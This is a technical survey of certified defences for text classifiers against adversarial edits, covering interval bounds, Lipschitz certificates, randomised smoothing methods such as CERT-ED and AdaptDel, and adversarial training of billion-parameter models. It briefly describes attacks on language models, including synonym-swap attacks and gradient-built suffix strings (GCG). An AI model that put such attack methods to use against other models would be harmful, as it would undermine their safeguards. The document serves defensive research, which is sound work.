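Here $z$ is a training text with its label, $f$ is the ordinary loss, $u^{\text{final}}$ is the upper bound on the loss, and $\kappa$ is the weight on that bound. The final $\kappa$ for film reviews was 0.8. If the unedited "good film" scores 0.5, its ordinary loss is 0.47, and with an upper bound of 0.60 the combined loss is 0.2 × 0.47 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.57. Every step of the bound calculation is differentiable almost everywhere, so the network can be trained by ordinary gradient descent.

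At the start of training the bounds are too loose to be of much use, so Jia and colleagues introduce the certified term gradually. They raise $\kappa$ from 0 to its final value in equal steps, over 40 epochs for the convolutional network. Meanwhile they let the boxes grow from a point to full size:

$$\ell_{ij} \leftarrow \phi(x_i)_j - \epsilon\,\big(\phi(x_i)_j - \ell_{ij}\big), \qquad u_{ij} \leftarrow \phi(x_i)_j + \epsilon\,\big(u_{ij} - \phi(x_i)_j\big)$$

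with $\epsilon$ rising from 0 to 1. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the contribution of "good" in the example lies between 0.7 and 0.9 instead of between 0.6 and 1.0.

They also tested which part of the schedule matters. These are certified accuracies on 1,000 film reviews from the development set:

| Network | Both rise | Full boxes from the start | Full $\kappa$ from the start | Both full from the start |
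|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 68.8% | 46.6% | 69.8% | 66.3% |
| Convolutional | 72.5% | 67.6% | 74.5% | 65.3% |
| LSTM | 62.5% | 43.7% | 63.0% | 62.0% |

The bag-of-words network averages the embeddings, the convolutional one processes short runs of neighbouring words, and the LSTM (long short-term memory) processes the words in order, carrying a state from each to the next. Growing the boxes gradually helped all three, while raising $\kappa$ gradually was slightly worse than holding it fixed. Oddly, two of the networks did much better when both the boxes and $\kappa$ started at their full values than when only the boxes did, and Jia and colleagues don't explain why.

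### The film-review experiment

The main experiment compares three ways of training on IMDB reviews. Data augmentation here means adding four randomly edited copies of each training review. The attack is the genetic algorithm, run on 1,000 test reviews, and IBP gives the certified accuracy on the same reviews:

| Network | Normal: attack | Normal: certified | Augmented: attack | Augmented: certified | IBP: attack | IBP: certified |
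|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 9.6% | 0.8% | 34.6% | 3.5% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Convolutional | 7.9% | 0.1% | 35.2% | 0.3% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM | 6.9% | 0.0% | 33.0% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 63.0% |

IBP training lowers the same bound that the certificate uses, so it tends to produce networks on which that bound is tight. As a result, certified accuracy comes close to accuracy under attack.

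Certified training lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. The certified network scored only 86% on the unedited reviews it was trained on, less than the normal network scored on reviews it had never seen, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that the many permitted edits may act as noise, or that loose bounds may hinder training.

They ran a second test on SNLI, where a network judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could edit only the second sentence. The best accuracy under attack was 75.0% with IBP training and 70.8% with augmentation, a far smaller gap than on IMDB. This is probably partly because there are fewer words to swap, so randomly edited copies cover a larger share of the possible edits. The augmented networks' certified accuracy was still below 8%. Clean accuracy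 for the bag-of-words network fell from 83% to 79%.

IBP training took two to four times as long per epoch as normal training. Issuing certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds.

The normally trained network had been over 70% confident in the correct label for 92% of the reviews that the attack flipped, compared with only 14% for the IBP-trained network. The attack either fooled the IBP-trained network by changing a couple of words or failed, and it almost never succeeded through the long chains of swaps that work against ordinary networks.

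### Where the looseness comes from

Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks the range of each number but not how the numbers depend on each other. For example, if $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and a network computes $x - x$, the result is always 0. IBP subtracts the largest second term from the smallest first term to get −2, then does the reverse to get 2, and returns the interval [−2, 2].

Interval bounds are often loose in real networks because many neurons depend on the same word. For a box of inputs, the bound on each neuron in a single linear layer is exact, since some corner of the box pushes that neuron to its limit. But different neurons reach their limits at different corners, and the calculation for the next layer assumes that they all do so at once.

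The error can multiply with depth. Suppose each neuron in a layer has 256 inputs, with weights of size 1/16 and random signs. If the inputs move independently, their effects mostly cancel, and the output moves about as much as a single input does. IBP adds up the absolute values, so the interval becomes 256 × 1/16 = 16 times wider. Three such layers would make it about 4,000 times wider, though activation functions can undo some of the widening. Jia and colleagues point to long chains of calculation as a likely reason for the LSTM's lower score.

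Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives even looser bounds for transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. Transformers rely on self-attention, in which each position in the text takes a weighted average of information from all positions. The weights come from multiplying pairs of vectors and passing the results through softmax. An edit to one word can therefore change both the weights and the information they multiply, and IBP treats these changes as unrelated. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP's bounds on BERT were too loose to give any usable result.

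### Linear bounds for transformers

One remedy is to bound each neuron with sloping lines instead of constants. For example, when $x$ is between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/2$ by [−0.5, 1.5]. But on this range $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between the lines $x/2$ and $x/2 + 1/2$. Subtracting $x/2$ from both lines cancels the $x$ and leaves [0, 0.5], which is the exact range.

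Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, extended this technique to self-attention. The difficult part is the product of two uncertain numbers. If $x$ lies in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$, then $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$ can't be negative, and neither can $(x - l_x)(u_y - y)$. Multiplying these out gives a lower and an upper bound that are both linear:

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y$$

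They measured the result as a certified radius, meaning how far one word's embedding can move in any direction before the proof fails. For comparison, they also tried every word in the vocabulary and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the label. The averages below are for ten Yelp reviews of at most 32 words:

| Layers | Radius with intervals | Radius with linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
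|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Increasing the transformer's depth from one layer to three reduced the radius certified by interval bounds by a factor of more than 400,000, and the radius certified by linear bounds by a factor of about seven. The actual distance to a word that changes the prediction hardly changed, so the drop reflects looser bounds rather than a less robust network. The comparison puts IBP at a disadvantage because these transformers were apparently trained in the ordinary way, and ordinary training makes interval bounds useless even for Jia and colleagues' small convolutional network.

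Linear bounds also loosen with depth, and three layers is few compared with the 12 in the standard version of BERT, which Shi and colleagues left out as too hard to verify tightly. A radius is also different from certified accuracy against synonym swaps. A radius of 0.072 protects against a synonym only if its embedding is within that distance of the original word's.

Progress since then has been gradual. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter bounds for softmax and verifies more inputs with them, including on a transformer trained on film-review sentences from SST-2. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) works on tighter bounds for self-attention and still describes transformer verification as at a very early stage.

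### Lipschitz certificates for character edits

IBP needs a text of fixed length, so it has no natural way to handle inserted or deleted characters. Unrestricted replacements are also a problem because if any character can change to any other, every position gets the same box, and the boxes together contain every text of that length.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid boxes by bounding how much a single edit can change the classifier's output. Let $g(S)$ be the margin on text $S$, the score of the correct class minus that of a rival class. A Lipschitz constant $G$ is a number for which

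$$|g(S) - g(S')| \le G \cdot d_{\text{Lev}}(S, S')$$

holds for all pairs of texts, where $d_{\text{Lev}}$ is the edit distance. The certificate then covers $\lfloor g(S)/G \rfloor$ edits against that rival. With a margin of 2.7 and a constant of 1, it covers two.

To find $G$, the method bounds each layer separately and multiplies the results. A convolutional layer with a ten-character window processes each character in ten positions, so its constant is a sum of ten terms. The method measures the distance between vector sequences of different lengths using ERP distance, an extension of edit distance. During training, it divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below. Issuing a certificate then takes only one ordinary run of the classifier.

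When only one edit is allowed, brute force can check every variant of a text and give the true robust accuracy. On AG News, the classifier with the 38.80% certified accuracy had 74.80% clean accuracy and 62.07% true robust accuracy. Its accuracy under a strong character-level attack was 62.20%, so nearly all of the gap between that figure and the certified accuracy came from the looseness of the certificate. An adapted version of IBP certified 29.10% and took 32 seconds per text, longer than brute force, while the Lipschitz certificate took about a hundredth of a second. The adapted IBP certified more than the Lipschitz method on SST-2 and IMDB, but there is little reason to use a bound that is slower than checking every case.

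The constraint on the layers reduced a one-layer network's accuracy on SST-2 validation sentences from 87.2% with ordinary training to 66.6%, where always guessing the more common label would score 55.7%. Certified accuracy for one edit was only 7.2%. The method doesn't cover transformers, because standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant and a single edit can change how the tokenizer splits a text.

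### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, also limit sensitivity, but with a separate limit for each pair of input and output. Their growth bound matrix $M$ holds, for every output $i$ and input $j$, a number that the size of the derivative never exceeds. If the embeddings move by $\delta$, it follows that

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

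Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of $M$. An epoch on IMDB took 25 seconds for a bidirectional LSTM, compared with nearly five minutes for IBP.

The convolutional network kept a clean accuracy of 90.2% on IMDB, while IBP's fell to 81.7%. The convolutional network's accuracy was 76.3% under PWWS and 84.3% under an attack based on particle swarm optimisation (PSO), while IBP's was 75.9% under both. The 84.3% is accuracy under attack, although Bouri and Saoud call it "certified robust accuracy". The inequality could in principle certify individual reviews, but Bouri and Saoud don't report how many it certifies in their comparison with IBP. Without that count, the result shows only that three attacks failed to lower accuracy further, and a network with very small derivatives may give such attacks little signal to follow.

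Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a penalty on curvature, meaning how quickly the derivatives themselves change. With $T_{ijk}$ as a limit on the second derivatives, their bound is

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|$$

The first sum is already a valid bound because $M$ limits the derivative everywhere. They describe the guarantee with the second term as tighter, but that term is never negative, so adding it can only loosen the bound. A curvature term would tighten the bound if the first term used the actual derivative at $x$. For LSTMs, they also compute the curvature limits only for the last step in each reading direction, which isn't enough to certify a whole review.

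The reported gain of up to 23.4 points appears to compare accuracies measured on different sets of texts. Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the network had classified correctly. On Yahoo questions sorted by topic, their convolutional network could therefore score 90.7% under the PSO attack with a clean accuracy of only 63.3%. Over all texts, its accuracy under attack is about 0.907 × 63.3% = 57.4%. The 2025 method scored 67.3%, apparently on all texts, since its figures and those of the other defences are below their clean accuracies. If so, Bouri and colleagues' method is behind the 2025 method in all twelve comparisons, which cover two datasets, two networks and three attacks.

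### Edits outside the certificate

Jia and colleagues' certificates prove robustness only to substitutions of the listed synonyms. An attacker can use any other word, and a misspelling is especially convenient. For IMDB, the software deletes every word outside a 50,000-word vocabulary before passing the review to the network, so misspelling "terrible" as "terible" would probably remove the word from the input. The certificate doesn't cover deletions.

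Jia and colleagues had a good reason for this rule. The attacker can't swap words outside the vocabulary, so a network could be certified by basing its predictions on those words, without becoming robust to any substitution. The same shortcut exists within the vocabulary, where 24,389 words have no listed neighbours and so can't be swapped either.

The certificate also doesn't cover inserted words. All three IMDB networks average over the positions in a review, so extra sentences can shift the average towards the wrong label. Certificates based on classifying many random variants of a text can cover insertions and deletions, but they hold only with high probability.

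Some listed words also change the meaning. In the attacks Jia and colleagues print, "worst" becomes "toughest", "beautiful" becomes "handsome", "till" becomes "unless", and a list of "really bad" Christmas films becomes one of "really wicked" films. A network certified on such a review must give both versions the same label, although "wicked" can be high praise. Poor synonyms like these may account for some of the lost clean accuracy, since the network must ignore differences that help it judge sentiment. A stricter list would let the network use some of those differences, but it would also leave an attacker more words that the list doesn't cover.

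## Certificates from random substitution, masking and deletion

Interval bounds loosen at every layer, so they give no usable result for BERT. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it needs only the classifier's answers. It works by taking a vote:

1. Make many random variants of the text, for example by deleting words at random.
2. Run an ordinary classifier, known as the base classifier, on each variant.
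3. Return the label with the most votes.
4. Work out from the size of the majority how many edits the label is sure to survive.

The last step works because a small edit changes only some of the variants. Suppose the variants of the original text can be paired with those of the edited text so that 95% of the pairs are identical. The base classifier gives identical texts the same label, so the edit can change at most 5% of the votes. The leading label loses at most five percentage points and its rival gains at most five, so the edit cannot change the prediction if the lead is above ten points.

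Random deletion can alter a 231-word review in $2^{231}$ ways, too many to count the full vote. Smoothing therefore estimates the vote shares from a random sample of variants and allows for sampling error. If the classifier labels 3,600 of 4,000 variants "positive", the true share is at least 89% with 97.5% confidence. If it labels 90 of 100 "positive", the lower limit at the same confidence is 82%. The certificate uses this lower limit for the leading label and a corresponding upper limit for the rival label.

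Hauser and colleagues' vote over eight randomly altered copies was a similar defence, but it came without a proof.

### Random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applied smoothing to synonym swaps. It gives each word two lists. The synonym list holds the words an attacker may substitute, which are those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original word. The sampling list holds up to 100 words. To make a variant of a text, SAFER replaces every word with a random draw from that word's sampling list.

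If an attacker swaps "good" for "fine", the defence draws from the list for "fine" instead. When the two lists share 98 of their 100 words, 98% of the draws can stay the same. Let $q_i$ be the smallest such overlap between word $i$ and any of its synonyms. If the attacker may swap every word, the label is safe when

$$g(y) - g(y') > 2\Big(1 - \prod_i q_i\Big)$$

where $g(y)$ and $g(y')$ are the vote shares of the leading label and its closest rival on the original text. With 20 replaceable words and an overlap of 0.99 each, the product is 0.82, so the lead must exceed 36 points. With an overlap of 0.95, the required lead is 128 points, which is impossible.

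The overlaps therefore have to be almost complete. Ye and colleagues achieve this by building the sampling lists from chains of synonyms. If a word's chain contains fewer than 100 words, every word in the chain gets the same list, so the overlap is exactly 1 and swapping words within the chain can't affect the vote. However, this also means the smoothed classifier can't distinguish between those words, much as if they shared one embedding.

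The maximum list size controls this trade-off. With a convolutional network on IMDB, a maximum of 20 words gave 88.5% clean accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy. A maximum of 100 words gave 88.1% and 81.2%. At 1,000 words, the gap between clean and certified accuracy almost closed, but only because clean accuracy fell to 67.5%.

The left side of the condition depends only on the labels that the classifier gives to random variants, and the right side only on the word lists. SAFER therefore works with any classifier one can query, including networks that read characters or pieces of words. Ye and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone cannot give a tighter bound.

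SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% with BERT on IMDB. The best network trained with interval bounds reached 79.7%, and SAFER reached 81.2% with the same type of network, so most of the improvement came from being able to use BERT. On Amazon reviews, certified accuracy was 24.9% with SAFER and 14.0% with interval bounds.

Ye and colleagues compare SAFER's certified accuracy of 87.35% with the 20.1% accuracy of an undefended BERT under TextFooler, and conclude that SAFER would score at least 87.35% under the same attack. This conclusion follows only if all of TextFooler's substitutions come from SAFER's synonym lists.

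### Random masks

A defender rarely knows an attacker's word list. RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, doesn't need one. It replaces a large random share of the words with mask tokens. If the masks cover every word that the attacker changed, the masked text is identical to the original text masked in the same places, whatever the new words are.

For a text of $n$ words with $s$ left visible and $d$ changed by the attacker, the chance that at least one changed word stays visible is

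$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}$$

and a lead of more than $2\Delta$ is safe. In a 100-word text with 10 visible words, four changed words give $\Delta = 0.35$, which requires a lead of 70 points. Five require 83 points. If the leading label has 90% of the votes and its rival 10%, the certificate therefore covers any four substitutions.

The masking certificate doesn't cover insertions. Masking preserves the length of the text, so a 101-word text can never produce the same masked text as a 100-word one.

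### Why random deletion is enough

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) solved this by deleting words (or other units) instead of masking them. It deletes each one independently with the same probability, called the deletion rate. The certificate covers an attacker who inserts, deletes and substitutes units, even though the defence only deletes them.

Suppose a spammer changes "claim your free prize now" to "claim your prize right now". The two texts share the sequence "claim your prize now". If random deletion removes "free" from the first and "right" from the second, each text is reduced to a random selection from the same four words, so the base classifier can't respond differently to the two texts.

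The proof applies this idea to any pair of texts, using their longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order. Let $p$ be the deletion rate and $r$ the number of edits:

- If the attacker inserts $r$ words, random deletion removes all of them with probability $p^r$. What is left is an ordinary variant of the original.
- If the attacker deletes $r$ words, random deletion would have removed those words from the original with probability $p^r$, which leaves an ordinary variant of the edited text.
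- If the attacker substitutes $r$ words, each text has $r$ words that the other lacks. The matching variants are those in which all $r$ are gone, and they again have probability $p^r$.

With substitutions, the leading label can lose up to $1 - p^r$ of the vote and a rival can gain as much, so the label is safe if it leads by more than twice this amount.

RS-Del's certificate was for two classes. In CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues extended it to any number of classes and applied it to ordinary text. They show that substitutions are the worst case, so one formula covers every mixture of edits:

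$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p}\left(1 - \frac{\mu_y - \mu_{y'}}{2}\right)\right\rfloor$$

Here $\mu_y$ is the lower limit on the leading label's vote share and $\mu_{y'}$ is the upper limit on the rival's.

For example, suppose the deletion rate is 90% and the two limits are 0.9 and 0.1. Half the lead is 0.4, and $\log_{0.9} 0.6$ is 4.85, which rounds down to a certified radius of 4. Four substitutions can reduce the 80-point lead by at most $2(1 - 0.9^4)$, or 69 points, but five could reduce it by up to 82.

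Against an attacker who can only insert words, the radius in this example is 5, and against one who can only delete them it is 15. (CERT-ED's own list of formulas has these two the other way round, because it counts the edits that turn the altered text back into the original.)

The deletion rate also limits the certified radius $r$. Even a unanimous vote is safe only while $p^r$ is above one half, so the largest possible radius is 3 at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%. At 50%, no text can be certified against even one edit.

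RS-Del was first applied to malware detection, where the input is a program's sequence of bytes. It reached a certified accuracy of 91% for edits of up to 128 bytes, with a few thousand queries to the model. Checking every possible edit would take more than $10^{308}$ queries. With a simple majority vote, certifying a radius of 128 bytes requires a deletion rate above 99.4%, which a long program file can tolerate much better than an email can.

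### Results on ordinary text

Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED with RoBERTa on five datasets. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on texts with randomly deleted words, since a network trained only on complete sentences handles fragments badly. For each test text, they used 1,000 variants to choose the label and another 4,000 to compute the radius, at 95% confidence. An edit here applies to a whole word.

Each cell gives the clean accuracy and the median certified radius:

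| Dataset | Average words | No defence | 80% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3%, 2 | 91.7%, 3 | 87.8%, 3 | 25.1%, 0 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8%, 3 | 97.8%, 6 | 97.8%, 10 | 84.2%, 25 |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 89.6%, 1 | 88.3%, 2 | 85.6%, 3 | 68.0%, 6 |
| LUN unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.9%, 3 | 98.3%, 6 | 96.1%, 10 | 86.9%, 19 |
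| SatNews satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 95.6%, 2 | 93.2%, 5 | 92.1%, 8 | 85.8%, 16 |

RoBERTa can recognise spam almost as well from about 11 random words of an email as from the whole message. At deletion rates of 80% and 90%, the median email and the median LUN article reach the ceiling, so the vote on them is nearly unanimous. Film reviews are about as long as the emails but fall well short of the ceiling.

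The follow-up paper *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) measured CERT-ED again at a 90% deletion rate, giving misclassified texts a radius of zero. The mean radius for emails was 5.03, and no radius can exceed 6 at this rate, so certified accuracy for one edit is at least 84%. For six edits it is at least 50%, because the median radius is 6. On IMDB, certified accuracy is at least 50% for two edits and at most 50% for three.

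A certificate for two edits covers changes to less than 1% of the words in an average film review. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on IMDB, TextFooler changed about 13 words per review, far more than the certificate covers. In AG News articles, it changed about nine words, while the median certified radius is three. The certificates are more useful against attacks that need few edits. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an attack called Clare got a spam email past an undefended classifier by inserting two words. CERT-ED certified the original email for three edits, so this attack could not have worked against CERT-ED.

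A word-level radius of two also covers any misspelling of two words, no matter how bad. But inserting a space into a word counts as two edits, because it replaces one word and adds another.

SAFER's 87% on IMDB can't be compared directly with CERT-ED's 50% or so for two edits, because the two certificates cover different edits. SAFER's certificate holds even if an attacker changes every word in the review, as long as each replacement is a listed synonym, while CERT-ED's covers replacements with any word but only in a couple of places.

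### Attacks on the smoothed classifier

Huang and colleagues also attacked the complete voting system. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 8.0% to 54.0% on IMDB, from 22.1% to 56.1% on AG News and from 36.2% to 95.5% on emails. CERT-ED beat RanMASK under TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug on all five datasets, by up to 9.3 percentage points. Results were mixed under Clare and a version of BAE that inserts words.

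Some of these scores overstate robustness because Huang and colleagues stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as failed. Every Clare attack on SatNews timed out, so the reported 93.2% accuracy under attack is the clean accuracy.

The AdaptDel experiments allowed attacks two hours per text but at most 3,000 queries. On 200 film reviews, CERT-ED scored 67.5% under Clare, compared with 82.3% in the earlier test. In the same experiments, FreeLB, which trains on perturbed embeddings, scored 73.5% under Clare but 10.0% under TextFooler, compared with 53.0% for CERT-ED. With only 200 reviews, the six-point difference between FreeLB and CERT-ED under Clare could easily be chance.

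### Adapting the deletion rate to length

A fixed deletion rate leaves 100 words of a 1,000-word review but only five of a 50-word one. AdaptDel raises the rate for longer texts. In the experiments, the rate for a text of $|x|$ words was

$$\psi(x) = \max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{|x|}\right)$$

with $k$ chosen so that a text of average length gets the minimum rate $p_{\min}$. For IMDB at a minimum of 90%, $k$ is 23. A 1,000-word review then loses 97.7% of its words and keeps about 23, which raises its ceiling from 6 substitutions to 29. A 100-word review stays at 90%, because a lower rate would reduce its radius.

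This complicates the proof because inserting a word now changes the text's length, and therefore the rate at which every other word is deleted, so matching variants no longer have equal probability. Huang and colleagues group the variants by the number of words they keep and calculate how much more or less likely each group becomes. They then assume the worst case, in which the leading label's votes lie in the groups whose probability falls most. The result depends only on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, so the algorithm can check every combination of these counts at one radius before trying the next.

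A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep for each group. The search took 8 to 12 hours per dataset on one Nvidia A100 processor.

Huang and colleagues report that the median size of the certified set, the texts a certificate covers, grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which is equivalent to only four or five more edits. Each additional edit to a 230-word text can put any of about 50,000 words in any of 230 places, which multiplies the size of the set by about ten million.

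The improvement is also relative to CERT-ED at a 90% deletion rate. Combining the results of the two papers shows what happens at 95%:

| Method | Emails: clean accuracy | Emails: median certified set | LUN: clean accuracy | LUN: median certified set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-ED, 90% | 97.8% | $10^{38.7}$ | 98.2% | $10^{37.7}$ |
| AdaptDel, at least 90% | 97.7% | $10^{38.8}$ | 97.9% | $10^{38.9}$ |
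| CERT-ED, 95% | 97.8% | $10^{67.0}$ | 96.1% | $10^{61.4}$ |
| AdaptDel, at least 95% | 97.7% | $10^{69.8}$ | 96.2% | $10^{65.7}$ |
| AdaptDel+ | 96.9% | $10^{72.7}$ | 95.1% | $10^{66.9}$ |

Most of AdaptDel's improvement over CERT-ED comes from deleting more words, which CERT-ED can do too. At equal minimum deletion rates, adapting the rate to text length adds less than one edit to the certified radius for the median text. It adds more for the longest texts, which is why AdaptDel's mean radius on emails at 90% is 6.25 and CERT-ED's is 5.03.

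Neither method does well on Yelp reviews, where the classifier predicts a rating from one to five stars. Clean accuracy falls from 69.3% to between 56% and 59%, and more than half of the reviews have no certificate or the wrong label. This is probably because neighbouring ratings split the vote.

### What a statistical guarantee costs

At a confidence level of 95%, up to one certificate in 20 could be wrong because of an unlucky sample. Raising the confidence level reduces this risk and need not shrink the certified radius. With 4,000 unanimous votes and a 90% deletion rate, the radius is 6 at both 95% and 99.9% confidence.

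Another problem is that the proof applies to the full vote, while a real system counts only a sample. In the earlier example with a radius of 4, four edits could reduce the lead from 80 points to 11, a vote of about 56% to 44%. A sample of 1,000 variants would almost always produce the right label. With 100 variants, which Huang and colleagues used in their attacks to save time, the wrong label would win about one time in eight.

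The computation these votes require is harder to avoid. A prediction takes 1,000 runs of the base classifier, and a certificate takes another 4,000. On an A100, CERT-ED took 3.3 seconds per email for both, and RanMASK took 13.9 seconds. CERT-ED is faster because deletion leaves only short fragments to classify. At its speed, a mail service that processed a million messages a day would need 38 A100s running constantly. By comparison, Jia and colleagues issued 1,000 interval-bound certificates in five seconds, although for a far smaller network.

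Each training epoch is faster with CERT-ED because deletion shortens the texts. An epoch on IMDB took 128 seconds, compared with 258 seconds without any defence, but CERT-ED needed about twice as many epochs.

### Short texts and decisive words

Heavy deletion leaves little of a short text. At a 99% deletion rate, a 38-word news summary disappears completely in 68% of the variants, and accuracy on AG News falls to 25%, the same as guessing among its four topics. Even at a 90% rate, clean accuracy on the shortest quarter of the articles was 89.4%, compared with 93.6% without a defence. The median certificate covered about two edits for that quarter and about four for the longest quarter. RanMASK did better on the shortest articles, perhaps because masks still show how long the text was and where the remaining words were.

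In these tests, the dataset with the shortest texts averages 38 words per text, so the results are weak evidence about single sentences. The film-review sentences in SST-2 average 17 words. At a 90% deletion rate, a sentence of that length would keep fewer than two words on average, and about one variant in six would be empty.

Deletion also makes text harder to classify when its meaning depends on combinations of words. If a review contains "not good", a 90% deletion rate leaves both words in 1% of the variants and "good" without "not" in 9%. The base classifier therefore has to rely on the rest of the review, which may be enough in a 200-word review but not in a five-word one.

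Word-level certificates also have this problem, because deleting "not" is a single edit that can reverse the correct label. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks, and that sentiment can depend on a single adjective. They argue that recognising fake news depends on features spread over the whole article.

Their results fit this explanation. At a 90% deletion rate, smoothing lowers clean accuracy by 5.2 points on film reviews but by only 0.2 on emails of the same average length. A classifier that depends on a few decisive words can't produce a nearly unanimous vote when most variants lack them, so it gets a small radius or none. These are also the cases where a certificate would be least appropriate.

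For spam, the more serious gap is that the certificates cover too few edits. A spammer can add a paragraph of harmless text, but the median certificate at a 95% deletion rate covers only ten added words.

### Large language models

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so it can be applied to the many large language models that are available only through an interface. But thousands of queries per text are expensive, and a user usually can't fine-tune such a model on masked text. Zeng and colleagues' masks would often leave it with text that makes little sense. In 2024, Ji and colleagues therefore had the language model fill in the masked words before classifying the text, which adds more queries.

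With *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to reduce both problems. A language model first ranks the words of the text by importance and keeps a fixed number of them. The method then makes variants by replacing random words with synonyms from WordNet and an embedding space, which needs no further queries. It converts the variants into vectors, groups similar ones and keeps only the largest group. The language model labels the remaining variants, and the method returns the majority label.

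The certificate is a modified version of RanMASK's in which the lead has to exceed $2\gamma\Delta$, where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, represents how well the synonyms preserve the meaning. Wang and colleagues report larger certified radii and less computation than earlier smoothing methods, on tasks including mathematical word problems and blocking jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

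Unlike CERT-ED's, these radii count substitutions in the shortened text rather than in the text that the attacker edits. One changed word in the original could alter the importance ranking and replace several words in the shortened version, which would use up the whole radius.

The synonyms also weaken the argument. RanMASK's proof works because a mask looks the same whatever word it hides. But if an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "rude" and the method replaces the hidden word with one of its synonyms, the variants will contain synonyms of "rude", so hiding the changed word no longer makes the two texts match. SAFER accounts for this by measuring how much the word lists overlap. In CluCERT, $\gamma$ would have to account for it, and a value below 1 is safe only if it holds for the worst words an attacker could choose.

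Wang and colleagues prove that the radius grows if discarding the smaller groups increases the leading label's share and reduces its rivals'. But the limit of $\gamma\Delta$ on how far an edit can shift the vote applies to the vote over all variants. An edit could also change which group is the largest, and the filtered vote might then shift much further. A certificate for the filtered vote would need its own limit on that shift.

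## Adversarial training at larger model sizes

Most of the experiments described so far used BERT or a close relative, with a few hundred million parameters at most. Developers now also build classifiers, such as content filters, from language models with billions of parameters. A larger model might be harder to fool or quicker to learn from attacked texts, but each training step takes more computation. Attacking it also takes more computation, since the attacker has to run it many times. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects on models whose sizes differ by a factor of about 1,500.

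### The models and tasks

Howe and colleagues used two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The ten Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, which makes them well suited to comparing sizes. Qwen2.5, from Alibaba, is more capable but has fewer sizes and a less transparent training process. To turn each language model into a classifier, they replaced its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs class scores. They then trained each classifier for three epochs on 20,000 labelled examples. The Pythia classifiers have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 ones between 0.5 and 14 billion.

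The six tasks are detecting spam, judging IMDB film reviews, picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, picking the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords match, and deciding which of two words is longer. Qwen2.5 was tested on only the first four. On most tasks, the small models do nearly as well as the large ones on clean text. For spam, the smallest Pythia classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 98% and the largest at least 99%. A difference in robustness between them is therefore unlikely to come from one model being worse at the task.

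### A string instead of a synonym

The attacks in this study append a short string of 10 or 25 tokens to the unchanged original text. One attack tries random strings until one works. Another builds the string token by token, keeping the candidates that push the classifier furthest toward an error. The strongest attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to improve the string step by step. The resulting string is usually gibberish.

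An appended string leaves the original message intact, so the correct label should stay the same. That assumption is easier to defend here than for TextFooler's synonym swaps, which have to preserve the meaning of each word they replace. In the password and word-length tasks, the instructions tell the model to ignore anything after the relevant words, so no string can change the right answer. For the other tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample by hand.

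The perturbation set is also different, because the same strings can be added to any text, however few synonyms its words have. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. Jia and colleagues' interval-bound certificates don't cover added strings, but CERT-ED's median certificate for emails at a 95% deletion rate would barely cover an added string of ten words.

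### The training loop

Adversarial training starts from the finished classifier and repeats three steps:

1. Attack a random sample of the training texts, using the current model, and add 200 attacked texts to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 texts, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest from the clean data.
3. Train on these 1,000 texts and save a copy of the model for testing.

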